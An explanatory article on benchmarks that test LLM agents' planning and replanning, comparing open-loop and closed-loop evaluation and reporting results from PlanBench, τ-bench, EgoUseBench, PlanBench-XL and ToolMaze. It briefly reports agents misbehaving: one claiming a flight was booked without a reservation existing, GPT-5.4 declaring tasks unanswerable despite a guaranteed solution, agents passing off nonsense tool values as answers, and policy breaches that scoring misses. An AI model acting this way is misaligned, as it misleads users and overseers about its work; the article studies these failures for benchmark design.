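# Testing how well LLM agents plan in changing environments: closed-loop benchmarks and their flaws

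## What is a closed-loop test of an agent's planning?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a lot of text how to write replies to text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop, where it calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a database lookup or a flight booking. Companies use agents for customer support, coding and research, and most of that work takes several tool calls in a workable order. The result of an early call often changes what the later calls should be. For example, an agent that finds a flight sold out has to look for another before it books the hotel.

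A plan is a set of future actions, with their order and dependencies, meant to reach a goal. Replanning means changing the remaining actions after a result or an event shows that the old plan will not work. Researchers test planning and replanning with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed scoring method. In open-loop evaluation, the evaluator grades the actions a model proposes against a record or a set of rules, and those actions never affect what the model sees next. In closed-loop evaluation, a program executes the agent's actions and the evaluator grades what follows, so the agent's own errors and recoveries affect the score. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the model's actions influence later states and observations.

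### The loop in symbols

The environment is everything the agent acts on: data, tools, rules, users and the clock. At step $t$ it is in some state $s_t$, which for an airline would include every seat, fare and reservation. The agent takes an action $a_t$, usually a tool call or a message. The environment moves to a new state and returns an observation, which is whatever the agent gets to read. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Its core looks like this:

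- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action.
- $O(o_t \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each observation, given the state and the action.
- $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the agent's policy: the probability that it picks action $a_t$ after the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. (The full definition also puts rewards into the history.)

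The policy depends only on the history, not on the state itself. For example, an agent doesn't know a fare until it takes an action to look it up. A sensible plan therefore often begins with steps that only gather information, and the agent can't always settle the later steps in advance. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and results in order.

### One problem, worked twice

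Blocksworld has long been a standard test bed for planning programs. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, and a single hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block or stack it on another block. It can only take a block with nothing on top of it.

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, used this domain to find out whether language models could write out whole plans. In one of their examples the red block sits on the blue one, the yellow block sits on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on top of red. The model received the rules in plain English, one solved problem, and then this one. GPT-4 answered with six moves:

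1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Unstack red from blue.
4. Put red down.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

A separate program, the validator, then checks the answer. Each action in a classical planning problem has preconditions (facts that must hold before it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). For instance, the hand must be holding a block to put it down, and afterwards the hand is empty and the block is on the table. The validator starts from the initial state and applies the actions in order. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the goal holds at the end. GPT-4's plan passes because the test accepts any valid plan, even though moves 3 and 4 are unnecessary (red was free to build on from the start) and the reference solution needs only four moves. This evaluation is open-loop because the model has finished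 before the validator runs.

*Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a closed-loop version, a simulated Blocksworld that the model has to operate through tools. The model reaches these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface that lets a model discover and call outside programs. Some tools return the rules and the current state, one checks a proposed plan without moving anything, and four carry out the moves. The simulator rejects illegal moves and returns an error message in ordinary language. Unlike PlanBench, it also limits the number of positions on the table, each of which has room for one stack.

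Suppose the table has three positions, and an agent tries to execute GPT-4's six moves. The first three succeed. Blue, orange and yellow now fill all three positions, and the hand is holding red. Move 4 fails because there is nowhere to put red down. The agent can't complete the plan as written, even though the validator passed it, and has to find a way forward from a state it did not intend to be in. It could stack red back on blue, pick up orange and stack it on red. Stacking red on yellow would work too.

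It matters how much of the plan the agent reconsiders at that point. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes agents that keep the initial plan and change only the next action from agents that rewrite all the remaining steps. In its notation, the second kind draws a new plan $P_t$ from a policy $\rho(P_t \mid g, c_t, P_{t-1})$, where $g$ is the goal, $c_t$ the record so far and $P_{t-1}$ the old plan. An open-loop planner has only $\rho(P_0 \mid g, o_1)$, where $o_1$ is the first observation. On the crowded table, changing one action can be enough. If the agent replaces "put red down" with "stack red on blue", moves 5 and 6 work as before. "Stack red on orange" is also legal, but it covers the block that the agent needs next. A closed-loop test catches this mistake because the simulator then rejects move 5.

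(With only two positions the goal is out of reach altogether, since shuffling blocks between two stacks never brings orange next to red. Jobs and colleagues include ten unsolvable scenarios among their fifty, and there the right answer is to recognise that no plan exists.)

PlanBench also has a test called replanning. A program executes part of a plan, stops when the hand is holding a block, and drops that block onto another stack. The model then gets a prompt describing the change and must write a new plan, which the validator checks from the altered state. This measures whether a model can plan from an unexpected state, but not whether it can notice that something has gone wrong or deal with the consequences of its new plan.

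Writing out a plan has become much easier for the best models. GPT-4 produced valid plans for about a third of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of a new, far harder set of problems than the strongest classical planner they tried. So a failure in a closed-loop test is now weaker evidence that the model can't put steps in order. It may instead have failed to gather information, follow rules or react to results.

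The MCP benchmark is still an easy closed-loop test. Nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and the team lists collapsing stacks and changing goals as future work. The agent can also use the plan checker to find out that the table is crowded before it touches a block, and the team's prompt for its own agent told it to check first. Ten of the scenarios are harder because the agent sees the names of only the top two blocks in each stack, so it may have to unstack blocks to identify the ones below before it can complete a plan. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model since overtaken, averaged 1.1 planning attempts on the basic scenarios and 3.1 on these.

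That agent used the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced, which is still the default in many agent benchmarks. The model writes a short passage of reasoning, takes an action, reads the observation, and repeats. The reasoning stays in the record that the model reads at the next step, so the model can use it to track or revise a plan, but it doesn't change the environment.

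### The parts of a closed-loop benchmark

The best-known example in customer service is *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The table compares its parts with those of the MCP Blocksworld.

| Part | What it does | Blocksworld through MCP | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sets the starting point and what counts as success | A starting and a goal arrangement of blocks | A customer's situation and wishes, with the correct database changes |
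| Environment | Holds the state and applies the actions | Simulated table and gripper | Shop or airline database, policy document, customer |
| Tools | Let the agent read and change the state | Rules, status, plan check, four moves | 15 functions in retail, 13 in airline |
| Simulated user | A language model that plays the customer | None | GPT-4, following a written instruction |
| Scaffold | Supplies the model with prompts, memory, tools and the action loop | ReAct loop with a seven-step prompt | Tool-calling loop with the policy in the prompt, at most 30 actions |
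| Verifier | Decides whether the run succeeded | Compares the final blocks with the goal | Compares the final database with the correct one, and looks for required information in the agent's messages |

In τ-bench, the agent can read the policy, but it sees the database only through its tools and learns what the customer wants only by talking to them. The customer can't see the agent's tool calls. The database responds predictably because each tool is a Python function, but the customer's wording varies from run to run because a language model samples it. The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, they return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the policy document. The airline's baggage allowance, for instance, depends on membership tier and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

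One retail task shows why the agent has to plan. A simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know the saving either way. The policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. So the agent has to look up the order and the prices, notice that it can't do both, work out both savings, and report them before acting. The correct run makes exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle with a refund to her credit card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

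If an agent starts with the exchange because it looks like the larger job, it uses up the only change allowed on the order and can't fix the mistake. An open-loop test could mark that first call as wrong, but it would not show what the agent does after the return fails and the customer is still waiting.

The score for a run is $r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its replies as it likes. This scoring is fair only if each task has exactly one correct final database, so the designers rewrote the customer instructions until trial runs revealed no ambiguity. They concede that an agent could get a perfect score while breaking the policy, for example by processing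 the return without first getting the customer's explicit consent.

Checking the database matters because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model together with its scaffold, the software around it. A comparison between models therefore has to use the same scaffold for each.

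*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that the whole test has to meet. Task validity holds when a task can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability being tested. Outcome validity holds when the verifier reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Both are hard to achieve, and τ-bench falls short, since an agent that returns empty responses passes some of its tasks.

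### Worlds that wait and worlds that do not

In τ-bench, as in the MCP Blocksworld, the environment doesn't change while the model thinks, so no other traveller can take the last seat before the agent sends its next message. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, loosens this a little by giving the simulated customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, the customer can also change the state, for example by switching off airplane mode or restarting the phone. The customer and agent still take turns, though, so nothing changes while the agent is thinking.

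*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without turn-taking. Its simulated smartphone has a clock that keeps running while the model generates text, and messages can arrive while the model is still reasoning. In one task, the agent must ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. So an agent can choose the right action and still fail because it took too long to choose.

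## Why is accuracy on single steps not enough?

A common open-loop test stops a recorded trajectory partway and has the model propose the next action. The evaluator compares the proposal with the recorded action, then moves on to the next recorded step even if the two differ. Step accuracy is the share of steps that match. It can be a poor guide to whether an agent finishes tasks, because errors add up over a task, the agent's own actions lead it into situations that nobody recorded, and the record contains only one of the sequences of actions that would work.

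### How errors add up

If an agent must get all $n$ steps of a task right, and gets each one right with probability $p$ independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. It would therefore complete a 20-step task 36% of the time with 95% accuracy per step, and 82% of the time with 99% accuracy.

Steps in real tasks aren't independent, so the same step accuracy can go with very different success rates. An agent that gets 100 steps wrong across 100 tasks of 20 steps each has a step accuracy of 95%. If one wrong step is enough to fail a task, the agent fails every task when each contains one error, but completes 95 when all the errors fall in five tasks.

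Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent undoes a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, its chance of finishing becomes $(1-(1-p)(1-r))^n$. With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, this is 82% over 20 steps, the same as for an agent that is right 99% of the time and never corrects anything. Some errors, such as the premature exchange in Mei Davis's τ-bench task, cannot be undone. Others make later errors more likely. If the model misreads a fare, the mistake stays in the record it rereads at every later step, and the model may choose a hotel to fit the wrong budget. A step-accuracy test measures neither recovery nor the effect of earlier errors on later ones, because it supplies a recorded history that usually contains no mistakes by the model.

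### What driving research found

Researchers on self-driving cars met this problem first, in early systems that learned to copy human drivers. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a small deviation from the human's behaviour can put such a car in a position that is rare in its training data. The car is then more likely to make another error, and may leave its route or crash. Open-loop scores based on distance from the human's path often don't measure whether the car can recover from its own mistakes.

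Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for driving systems that had been tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The closed-loop scores come from Bench2Drive, a simulator test with 220 short routes. Other traffic reacts to the car, which loses points for crashing, running red lights and driving slowly. Of seven systems, UniAD had the smallest open-loop distance error (0.73) but the second-worst driving score (37.7 out of 100). Hydra-NeXt had a larger error (0.92) and the best driving score (65.9).

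The study measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Since a smaller distance error is better, a useful error measure would give a value near −1. The study reports −0.36, though the seven pairs in its table give about −0.14. With only seven systems, neither value can be distinguished from chance. Earlier studies summarised in the paper also cast doubt on open-loop scores. The top open-loop entry in a 2023 competition drove poorly in closed loop. On another dataset, a simple network matched the best open-loop results using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

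NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, drops the comparison with the human's path. It takes a proposed four-second trajectory and works out what would happen if the car followed it while the other traffic moved as recorded:

$$\text{score} = \text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5 \cdot \text{safety margin} + 2 \cdot \text{comfort} + 5 \cdot \text{progress}}{12}$$

Any safe trajectory that makes progress can score well, including one that the human didn't choose. Across eight systems with both scores, this score had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. This suggests much of the older mismatch came from what the older score measured, not only from the lack of a loop. But eight is a very small sample. The systems also differed in sensors, network size and training data, and one system's closed-loop score can move by about 5 points between runs.

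The rankings differed most for a cautious system called SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. It was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop rank to slow driving. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds lowers the score on NAVSIM's progress measure by about 2%. Over a whole route, the same habit can make the car miss a green light, fall behind, collect penalties for slow driving and run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a likely mechanism, but they did not test it. The recorded traffic also hides some dangers. For instance, cutting in front of another car looks safe if that car just follows its recorded path.

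### What happened with web agents

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for agents that use websites. It tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read screenshots. The offline test used Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 web tasks with annotated actions. At each step the model received a saved copy of the page, and its answer counted only if it matched the annotated element and operation. In the online test, a program carried out the model's actions on live websites. In the results given here, people turned GPT-4V's descriptions of its actions into clicks, so the scores reflect how well it chose actions, not how well it located buttons.

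GPT-4V's offline step accuracy was between 62% and 65% on three test sets, whose tasks averaged six to eight actions. If steps were independent, it would have finished roughly 3% to 6% of such tasks, but it finished 51.1% of tasks on live websites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks that several plans can complete, since the offline test marks every plan except the annotated one as wrong. Scoring whole tasks offline would not fix this, because a single mismatch fails the task and the model cannot explore or correct itself.

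So step accuracy greatly understated GPT-4V's ability, and it was also a misleading measure of the gap between models. On new tasks from familiar websites, FLAN-T5, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web, had a step accuracy of 53.5%, against 61.9% for GPT-4V, but it finished only 8.9% of the live tasks. On unfamiliar websites, the gap in step accuracy was wider, at about 23 points. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

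*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an overall score can hide even when the agent acts on a working website. It simulates an assistant for someone wearing smart glasses. The agent sees first-person video and operates copies of a shop, a video site and a map site. The wearer might ask it to order more of the tortillas they are using. In the offline setting, the agent gets the whole video and all the wearer's requests before it starts. In the online setting, they arrive while it works. The verifier checks only the final state of the website, so mistakes that the agent corrects don't count. Because the agent's actions take effect in both settings, comparing them tests what changes when information arrives during the task, not how open-loop and closed-loop evaluation differ.

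Six models averaged nearly the same score on the same 200 tasks, 64.2% offline and 63.4% online. The open-weight qwen3.5-27b, for example, completed 83 tasks offline and 82 online. But 27 of its offline successes became failures online, and 26 failures became successes, so 53 of its 200 outcomes changed. The models attempted each task only once per setting, so chance may explain some of these changes. The best of the six, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026), completed 168 tasks offline and 174 online, and only 16 of its outcomes changed.

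In 15 of the tasks, a later scene shows that an earlier choice no longer fits, although the wearer says nothing new. Four of the six models did worse on these tasks online, and none did better. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro, a ByteDance model, fell from 86.7% to 53.3%. The average largely hides these drops because scores rose on other kinds of task, such as working out which of several objects the wearer meant.

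Another of their experiments shows how an agent's own actions can make the rest of a task harder. In 98 tasks, the wearer changed the request either early or after the agent had finished the first version. The final goal was the same in both cases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 73.5% of the tasks when the change came early and 53.1% when it came late.

In 26 tasks, the agent succeeded only when the change came early. In 20 of those, it found everything the wearer now wanted after the late change but left something extra in the cart or saved list, usually something it had chosen before the change. In one task, it had already saved a lesson on ironing a T-shirt when the wearer asked instead for a tutorial on operating the iron. It saved a suitable tutorial and stopped without removing the lesson. The late change left the agent fewer steps, but it had not run out of them in this task. A next-step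 test built from a clean recording would not contain the leftover lesson, so it could not show whether the agent would remove it.

### Next steps and whole plans

A model may choose sensible next steps and still be unable to plan a whole task. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in 4,209 open-loop cases, some with images or video. They took tasks from existing datasets and real user traffic, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to lengthen many of them, and checked the results by program, by model and by hand.

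In the whole-plan setting (1,109 cases, averaging about 12 steps), the model reads a request and a list of tools. It writes a strategy and an ordered list of tool calls, with arguments and a reason for each call. It sees no tool results, so when a call needs an earlier result, the model describes what that result will be. In the next-step setting (900 cases), the model also reads the first part of a recorded trajectory, including the tool results, and predicts the next one, two or three actions.

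A judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with a reference solution and is told to accept other routes that would work. It agreed with human annotators on 92% of 720 answers, but on only 81% when it couldn't see the reference. The judge first decides whether the answer is correct; a correct answer must have no errors. It then gives a grade from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, to separate near misses from hopeless answers. Finally, it marks which of six types of error the answer contains. The table gives the percentage of answers with each type of error for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. One answer can contain several errors.

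| Error type | What it means | GPT-5, whole plan | GPT-5, next steps | Qwen, whole plan | Qwen, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misunderstanding | Pursues something the user didn't ask for | 0.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out a subtask, or stops too early | 2.9 | 0.8 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Constraint violation | Breaks an explicit instruction | 16.4 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
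| Logic error | Uses a result it doesn't have yet, or puts steps in an impossible order | 6.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Tool misuse | Misunderstands what a tool does or needs | 2.3 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| Hallucination | Invents a tool or a fact | 3.8 | 0.0 | 25.5 | 2.4 |

GPT-5 was correct on 74.5% of the whole plans and 77.4% of the next-step cases. Qwen was correct on 21.8% and 60.2%. Its whole plans still had an average grade of 0.64, so many of the failures were near misses. The table shows that Qwen often broke an instruction or invented something over a whole plan, but rarely did either when it had the real results so far and only had to continue from them.

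These headline figures come from different sets of cases, and the next-step figure averages predictions of one, two and three actions. Sun and colleagues therefore compared whole-plan and next-step accuracy on the same 300 tasks, with a single next action to predict. GPT-5 got 80.0% of the whole plans and 87.3% of the next steps right, while Qwen got 31.7% and 74.3%. All twelve models tested did better on next steps, by an average of 34 percentage points.

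The two scores ranked the twelve models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, but models with similar next-step scores can still differ widely on whole plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87.0% of next steps right, almost as many as GPT-5, but only 72.3% of whole plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less than 5 points behind GPT-5 on next steps but nearly 22 points behind on whole plans.

The compounding formula, which assumes that errors are independent, fits these results quite well over two or three steps. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87.3% for one action to 77.7% for two and 67.3% for three, close to the predicted 76% and 67%. Qwen's fell from 74.3% to 61.0% and 45.3%, a little better than the predicted 55% and 41%.

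Raising the step score to the power of the number of steps doesn't give a reliable plan score. With 12 steps, this calculation predicts about 20% for GPT-5 and 3% for Qwen, far below the 80.0% and 31.7% they achieved. The grading probably explains part of the gap. The judge is instructed to count any doubt about a single step as an error, but to grade a whole plan mainly on whether it would solve the task. Errors may also cluster in the harder tasks.

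### When there are tools the task doesn't need

Real agents often have many more tools than a task requires. Sun and colleagues took 150 whole-plan and 150 next-step cases and added between two and ten tools that looked relevant but were useless for the task. If a user wanted to analyse a share price, for example, an added tool might download the company's logo.

GPT-5's accuracy on whole plans fell the most, from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on next steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12 points on whole plans and 1 on next steps. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed in either setting, but only 31% of its whole plans were correct to begin with, so that score had less room to fall.

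Part of GPT-5's drop comes from a scoring rule that required the judge to mark any use of an added tool as an error, even if the call would have done no harm. GPT-5 used such tools 115 times in about 750 plans, so the rule can explain at most 15 of the 22 points it lost. The rest must come from other faults, such as missing subtasks, which the judge found in about 9% of GPT-5's plans with added tools, compared with 2.9% in the main set.

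Two smaller settings cover tool failures and impossible tasks. In 300 cases, the recorded trajectory ends with a tool failing while a substitute is available. Qwen chose the substitute 77.7% of the time and GPT-5 76.3%, although Qwen's whole plans were much weaker. But this test scores only the first action after the failure and never executes it. In the other 400 cases, no valid plan exists, so the agent should refuse. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information.

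### Why researchers still use open-loop tests

Open-loop tests are fast and easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues point out that in driving, a closed-loop test can take hours per system, while an open-loop test is orders of magnitude faster and gives nearly the same result every time. A recorded history also puts every model at the same point in the same task. In a closed-loop test, an agent may fail long before it reaches the decision the researcher wants to study.

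Single-step scores can also help locate a fault. When a closed-loop run fails, the cause may be a bad plan, a malformed tool call, an unreliable service or a failure to recover. Sun and colleagues suggest reading single-step and closed-loop scores together. If a model's plans are good but its runs fail, the fault is probably in the execution.

They also checked whether repairing the faults that their judge finds makes agents more successful. On 200 tasks from τ²-Bench, a model wrote a plan, Gemini 3 Pro criticised it, and the model revised it once. The researchers then compared runs that followed the first draft with runs that followed the revision. For the three models they tried, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 41 percentage points, but the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Even that small gain may overstate the method's benefit, because the critic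 could see a reference solution, though it was told not to reveal it.

The individual scores help explain why the gain was so small. The judge accepted only 35% of the first drafts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the model earned an average reward of 0.56 with them, so it must have completed many tasks from faulty plans. After revision, 83.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans were correct, but its average reward was 0.69, so some of its runs went wrong despite a correct plan.

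## How do benchmarks test whether an agent replans when a tool fails?

Sun and colleagues' open-loop test of tool failures couldn't show whether an agent's new plan would work. A closed-loop test can, but to make it fair, its designers need to know which plans still work after the failure. PlanBench-XL and ToolMaze, two benchmarks from June 2026, solve this by building a graph of possible tool calls before writing the task.

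### Building a task from a graph

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which shares little with PlanBench except its name, simulates the records of an online shop. GPT-5.2 proposed 56 types of data that a shop might hold, such as an order ID or a refund status, and then proposed tools that take one to five of these types and return another. It also removed tools whose output a model could work out unaided, such as one that calculates a total price from a quantity and a unit price, and tools that no real shop would have, such as one that finds an order from a product's size.

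That left 185 working tools. The full library has 1,665 because each working tool also has five decoys and three replacements. The decoys are unreliable versions whose descriptions include a warning (for example, that the data may be out of date). The replacements appear only when the researchers block the original.

The graph tracks which types of data the agent has obtained so far. Call this set $s$. A tool $\tau$ needs the types $D_{\text{in}}(\tau)$ and returns the types $D_{\text{out}}(\tau)$. The agent can use it when

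$$D_{\text{in}}(\tau) \subseteq s,$$

and afterwards the set becomes

$$s' = s \cup D_{\text{out}}(\tau).$$

A small example, adapted from two in the paper, shows how this works. An agent knows a customer's user ID and has to find the status of their refund. Four tools are relevant:

- **A** takes a user ID and returns an order ID.
- **B** takes an order ID and returns a refund status.
- **C** takes an order ID and returns a return request ID.
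- **D** takes a return request ID and returns a refund status.

A program finds every valid plan by working backwards from the goal. For example, if the goal is to get a refund status, tools B and D both return one. B needs an order ID, which A can supply from the user ID, so A then B is a valid plan. D needs a return request ID, which C can supply from an order ID, so A, C, D is also valid. The program discards any set of tools that contains a smaller set that also works, then lists every sequence in which the tools in each remaining set can run.

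Real tasks are longer, because Liu and colleagues kept only those whose shortest plan takes at least five different calls. This left 327 tasks, whose shortest plans take five to nine calls. GPT-5.2 then turned each task into a request in ordinary language. In one task, an accounting team needs the account used for a purchase, and the only clue is the ID of a delivery attempt. One valid plan takes eight calls, going from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, the return request, the internal review of that return, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and finally the account.

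The agent can't see the graph or the library, so it has to find tools through a search function by describing the data it has, the data it wants, or both. Each search returns up to 30 tools, with working and unreliable ones mixed together, and the agent can call only tools that a search has returned. It has 100 turns for searches, calls and the final answer.

The verifier checks that the answer contains the correct value and that the agent got the right type of data from a working tool. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took a payment method ID from the customer's default payment method instead of the payment record for that purchase. The two IDs happened to match, so the answer was correct, but the verifier still marked the run as a failure because the agent had used the wrong type of data.

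### Blocking one route and leaving another

For the blocked runs, the researchers choose which tools to remove before the agent starts. In the main setting, they leave only one or two of the task's valid plans intact. When a search would have returned a blocked tool, the agent gets replacements instead. Suppose they block tool B in the refund example. There are three kinds of replacement:

- An **explicit** block looks just like B, but returns an error such as "endpoint unavailable" when the agent calls it.
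- A **silent** block also looks just like B, but returns a nonsensical value. In the paper's example, the refund status is "tuna".
- A **misleading** block is a related tool that does something else, such as returning the order's status. Its description gives its real function, so a careful agent can reject it without calling it.

In the main setting, all three appear together. An agent that calls the explicit block gets an error, but it still has the order ID. It can search again for tools that return a refund status and find D. D needs a return request ID, so the agent searches for a tool that provides one and finds C. Calling C and then D completes the task, but an agent that accepts "tuna" never starts searching for them.

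### How far accuracy fell

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks when nothing was blocked, around 30% in the standard blocked setting, and 11.36% when only the longest plan was left.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score without blocks, at 77.06%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.08%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 52.19% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.96%. The other five models scored below 4%, and two of them solved nothing. One of those two, Qwen3-8B, solved 86% of a separate set of tasks that needed only one search and one tool call, so it could use the search function and the tools but couldn't chain them.

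Liu and colleagues increased the blocking in stages for four models, and all four got worse as fewer plans remained. Accuracy also dropped sharply across models when only the longest plan was left. They take this as evidence that agents struggle to replan through longer detours. But a longer detour also makes the task longer, and accuracy generally fell with length even when nothing was blocked. Without a comparison between blocked tasks and unblocked ones that need equally many calls, it isn't clear how much of the fall to 11.36% comes from replanning rather than from the longer task.

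The failed runs also suggest that blocking worsens an existing problem. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures without blocks, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help with any valid plan, and never made progress again. Across the four models whose failures the researchers analysed, 78% of these unhelpful calls came after a search had already found a useful working tool.

GPT-5.4 also tended to give up. Excluding runs that ended in formatting errors, it finished 77% of its unblocked failures and 81% of its blocked ones by stating that it couldn't find the answer, although its prompt guaranteed that a solution existed. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until it ran out of turns. Telling the agents to continue didn't help much. In one experiment, the researchers sent a message to keep exploring whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times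 per run. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points.

With the same tools blocked, every model tested scored lowest when the replacements failed silently. After calling a silently failing tool, the four models used its false value in a later call 42% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 56% of the time. None of them ever used an error message in a later call. Misleading tools made up at most 3% of the replacements they called.

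In one run on the delivery-attempt task, GPT-5.4 accepted an odd value. The agent reached the payment method and called a tool for the account number, which returned an error. It then tried another version of the tool, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that as its answer.

### ToolMaze: four kinds of task, four kinds of failure

A low score on PlanBench-XL could come from poor searching, a failure to notice bad data or poor replanning. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, designed ToolMaze to vary the available detours and the type of failure separately. They wrote 270 simulated tools by hand, some of which look up or transform information while others take actions such as booking a flight. From these they built 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

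1. The task is a single chain of calls with no alternatives.
2. One step has a substitute, which may be one tool or a short chain.
3. A stretch of several calls can give way to a different chain of several calls.
4. The task is longer, averaging 11 calls, and has at least two places where the agent can choose between routes.

As in PlanBench-XL, the designers start with the graph, and a language model writes the request from it. A second model then tries to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the designers keep the task only if the reconstructed graph matches the original.

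Each task runs once without a failure and once with each of four failure types. An explicit failure returns an error code. A silent failure, which Zhu and colleagues call implicit, returns data in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative price, or the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing. A transient failure affects only the first call, so calling the tool again works. A permanent failure affects every call to that tool, so the agent has to find another way to complete the task or, on a level 1 task, stop and report the problem.

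ToolMaze has three measures. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task or, where no route is left, stops correctly. The recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent actually met the failure:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs that met the failure and handled it correctly}}{\text{runs that met the failure}}$$

An agent can recover from the failure and still fail the task because of a later mistake. The recovery cost measures wasted calls. For a run that met the failure, it is

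$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)} \cdot I_{\text{success}},$$

where $c$ is the number of calls the agent made from the first bad response to the end, $c^*$ is the smallest number that would have been enough, and $I_{\text{success}}$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that succeeds with five calls where four would do has a cost of 0.2, and any failed run has a cost of 1.

The average cost can make a model look more efficient than it is, because a run that never reached the failure counts as 0. Under silent permanent failures, for example, Qwen3.5-35B had a lower average cost than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (68% against 89%), but it also succeeded in fewer runs (4.5% against 8.5%). For its average cost to be so low, more than a quarter of Qwen's runs must have failed without reaching the faulty tool.

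Agents recovered from silent failures much less often than from explicit ones. Averaged over nine models, the recovery rate for transient failures was 81% when they were explicit and 28% when they were silent. For permanent failures, the rates were 38% and 18%. The two gaps average 37.15 percentage points, which the paper's abstract rounds to "around 37%", but the relative drop was more than half in both cases.

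Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly than ordinary task success as models get larger. With each tenfold increase in parameters, success on tasks without tool failures rose by about 18 points and recovery by about 5. This estimate comes from six open-weight models that differ in much besides size, so it is weak evidence about the effect of scaling.

### Replanning or trust?

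An agent can fail after a silent error because it can't find another route, or because it never doubted the result. Zhu and colleagues ran the failure tests with two prompts, which helps distinguish these causes. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every part of the task and to take every fact from a tool call, but doesn't mention failures. The warning prompt adds that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools may work. It tells the agent to check whether results make sense, and to stop if no available tool can do a required step.

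The table gives success rates in per cent. Where there are two figures, the first is with the standard prompt and the second with the warning.

| Model | No failure | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
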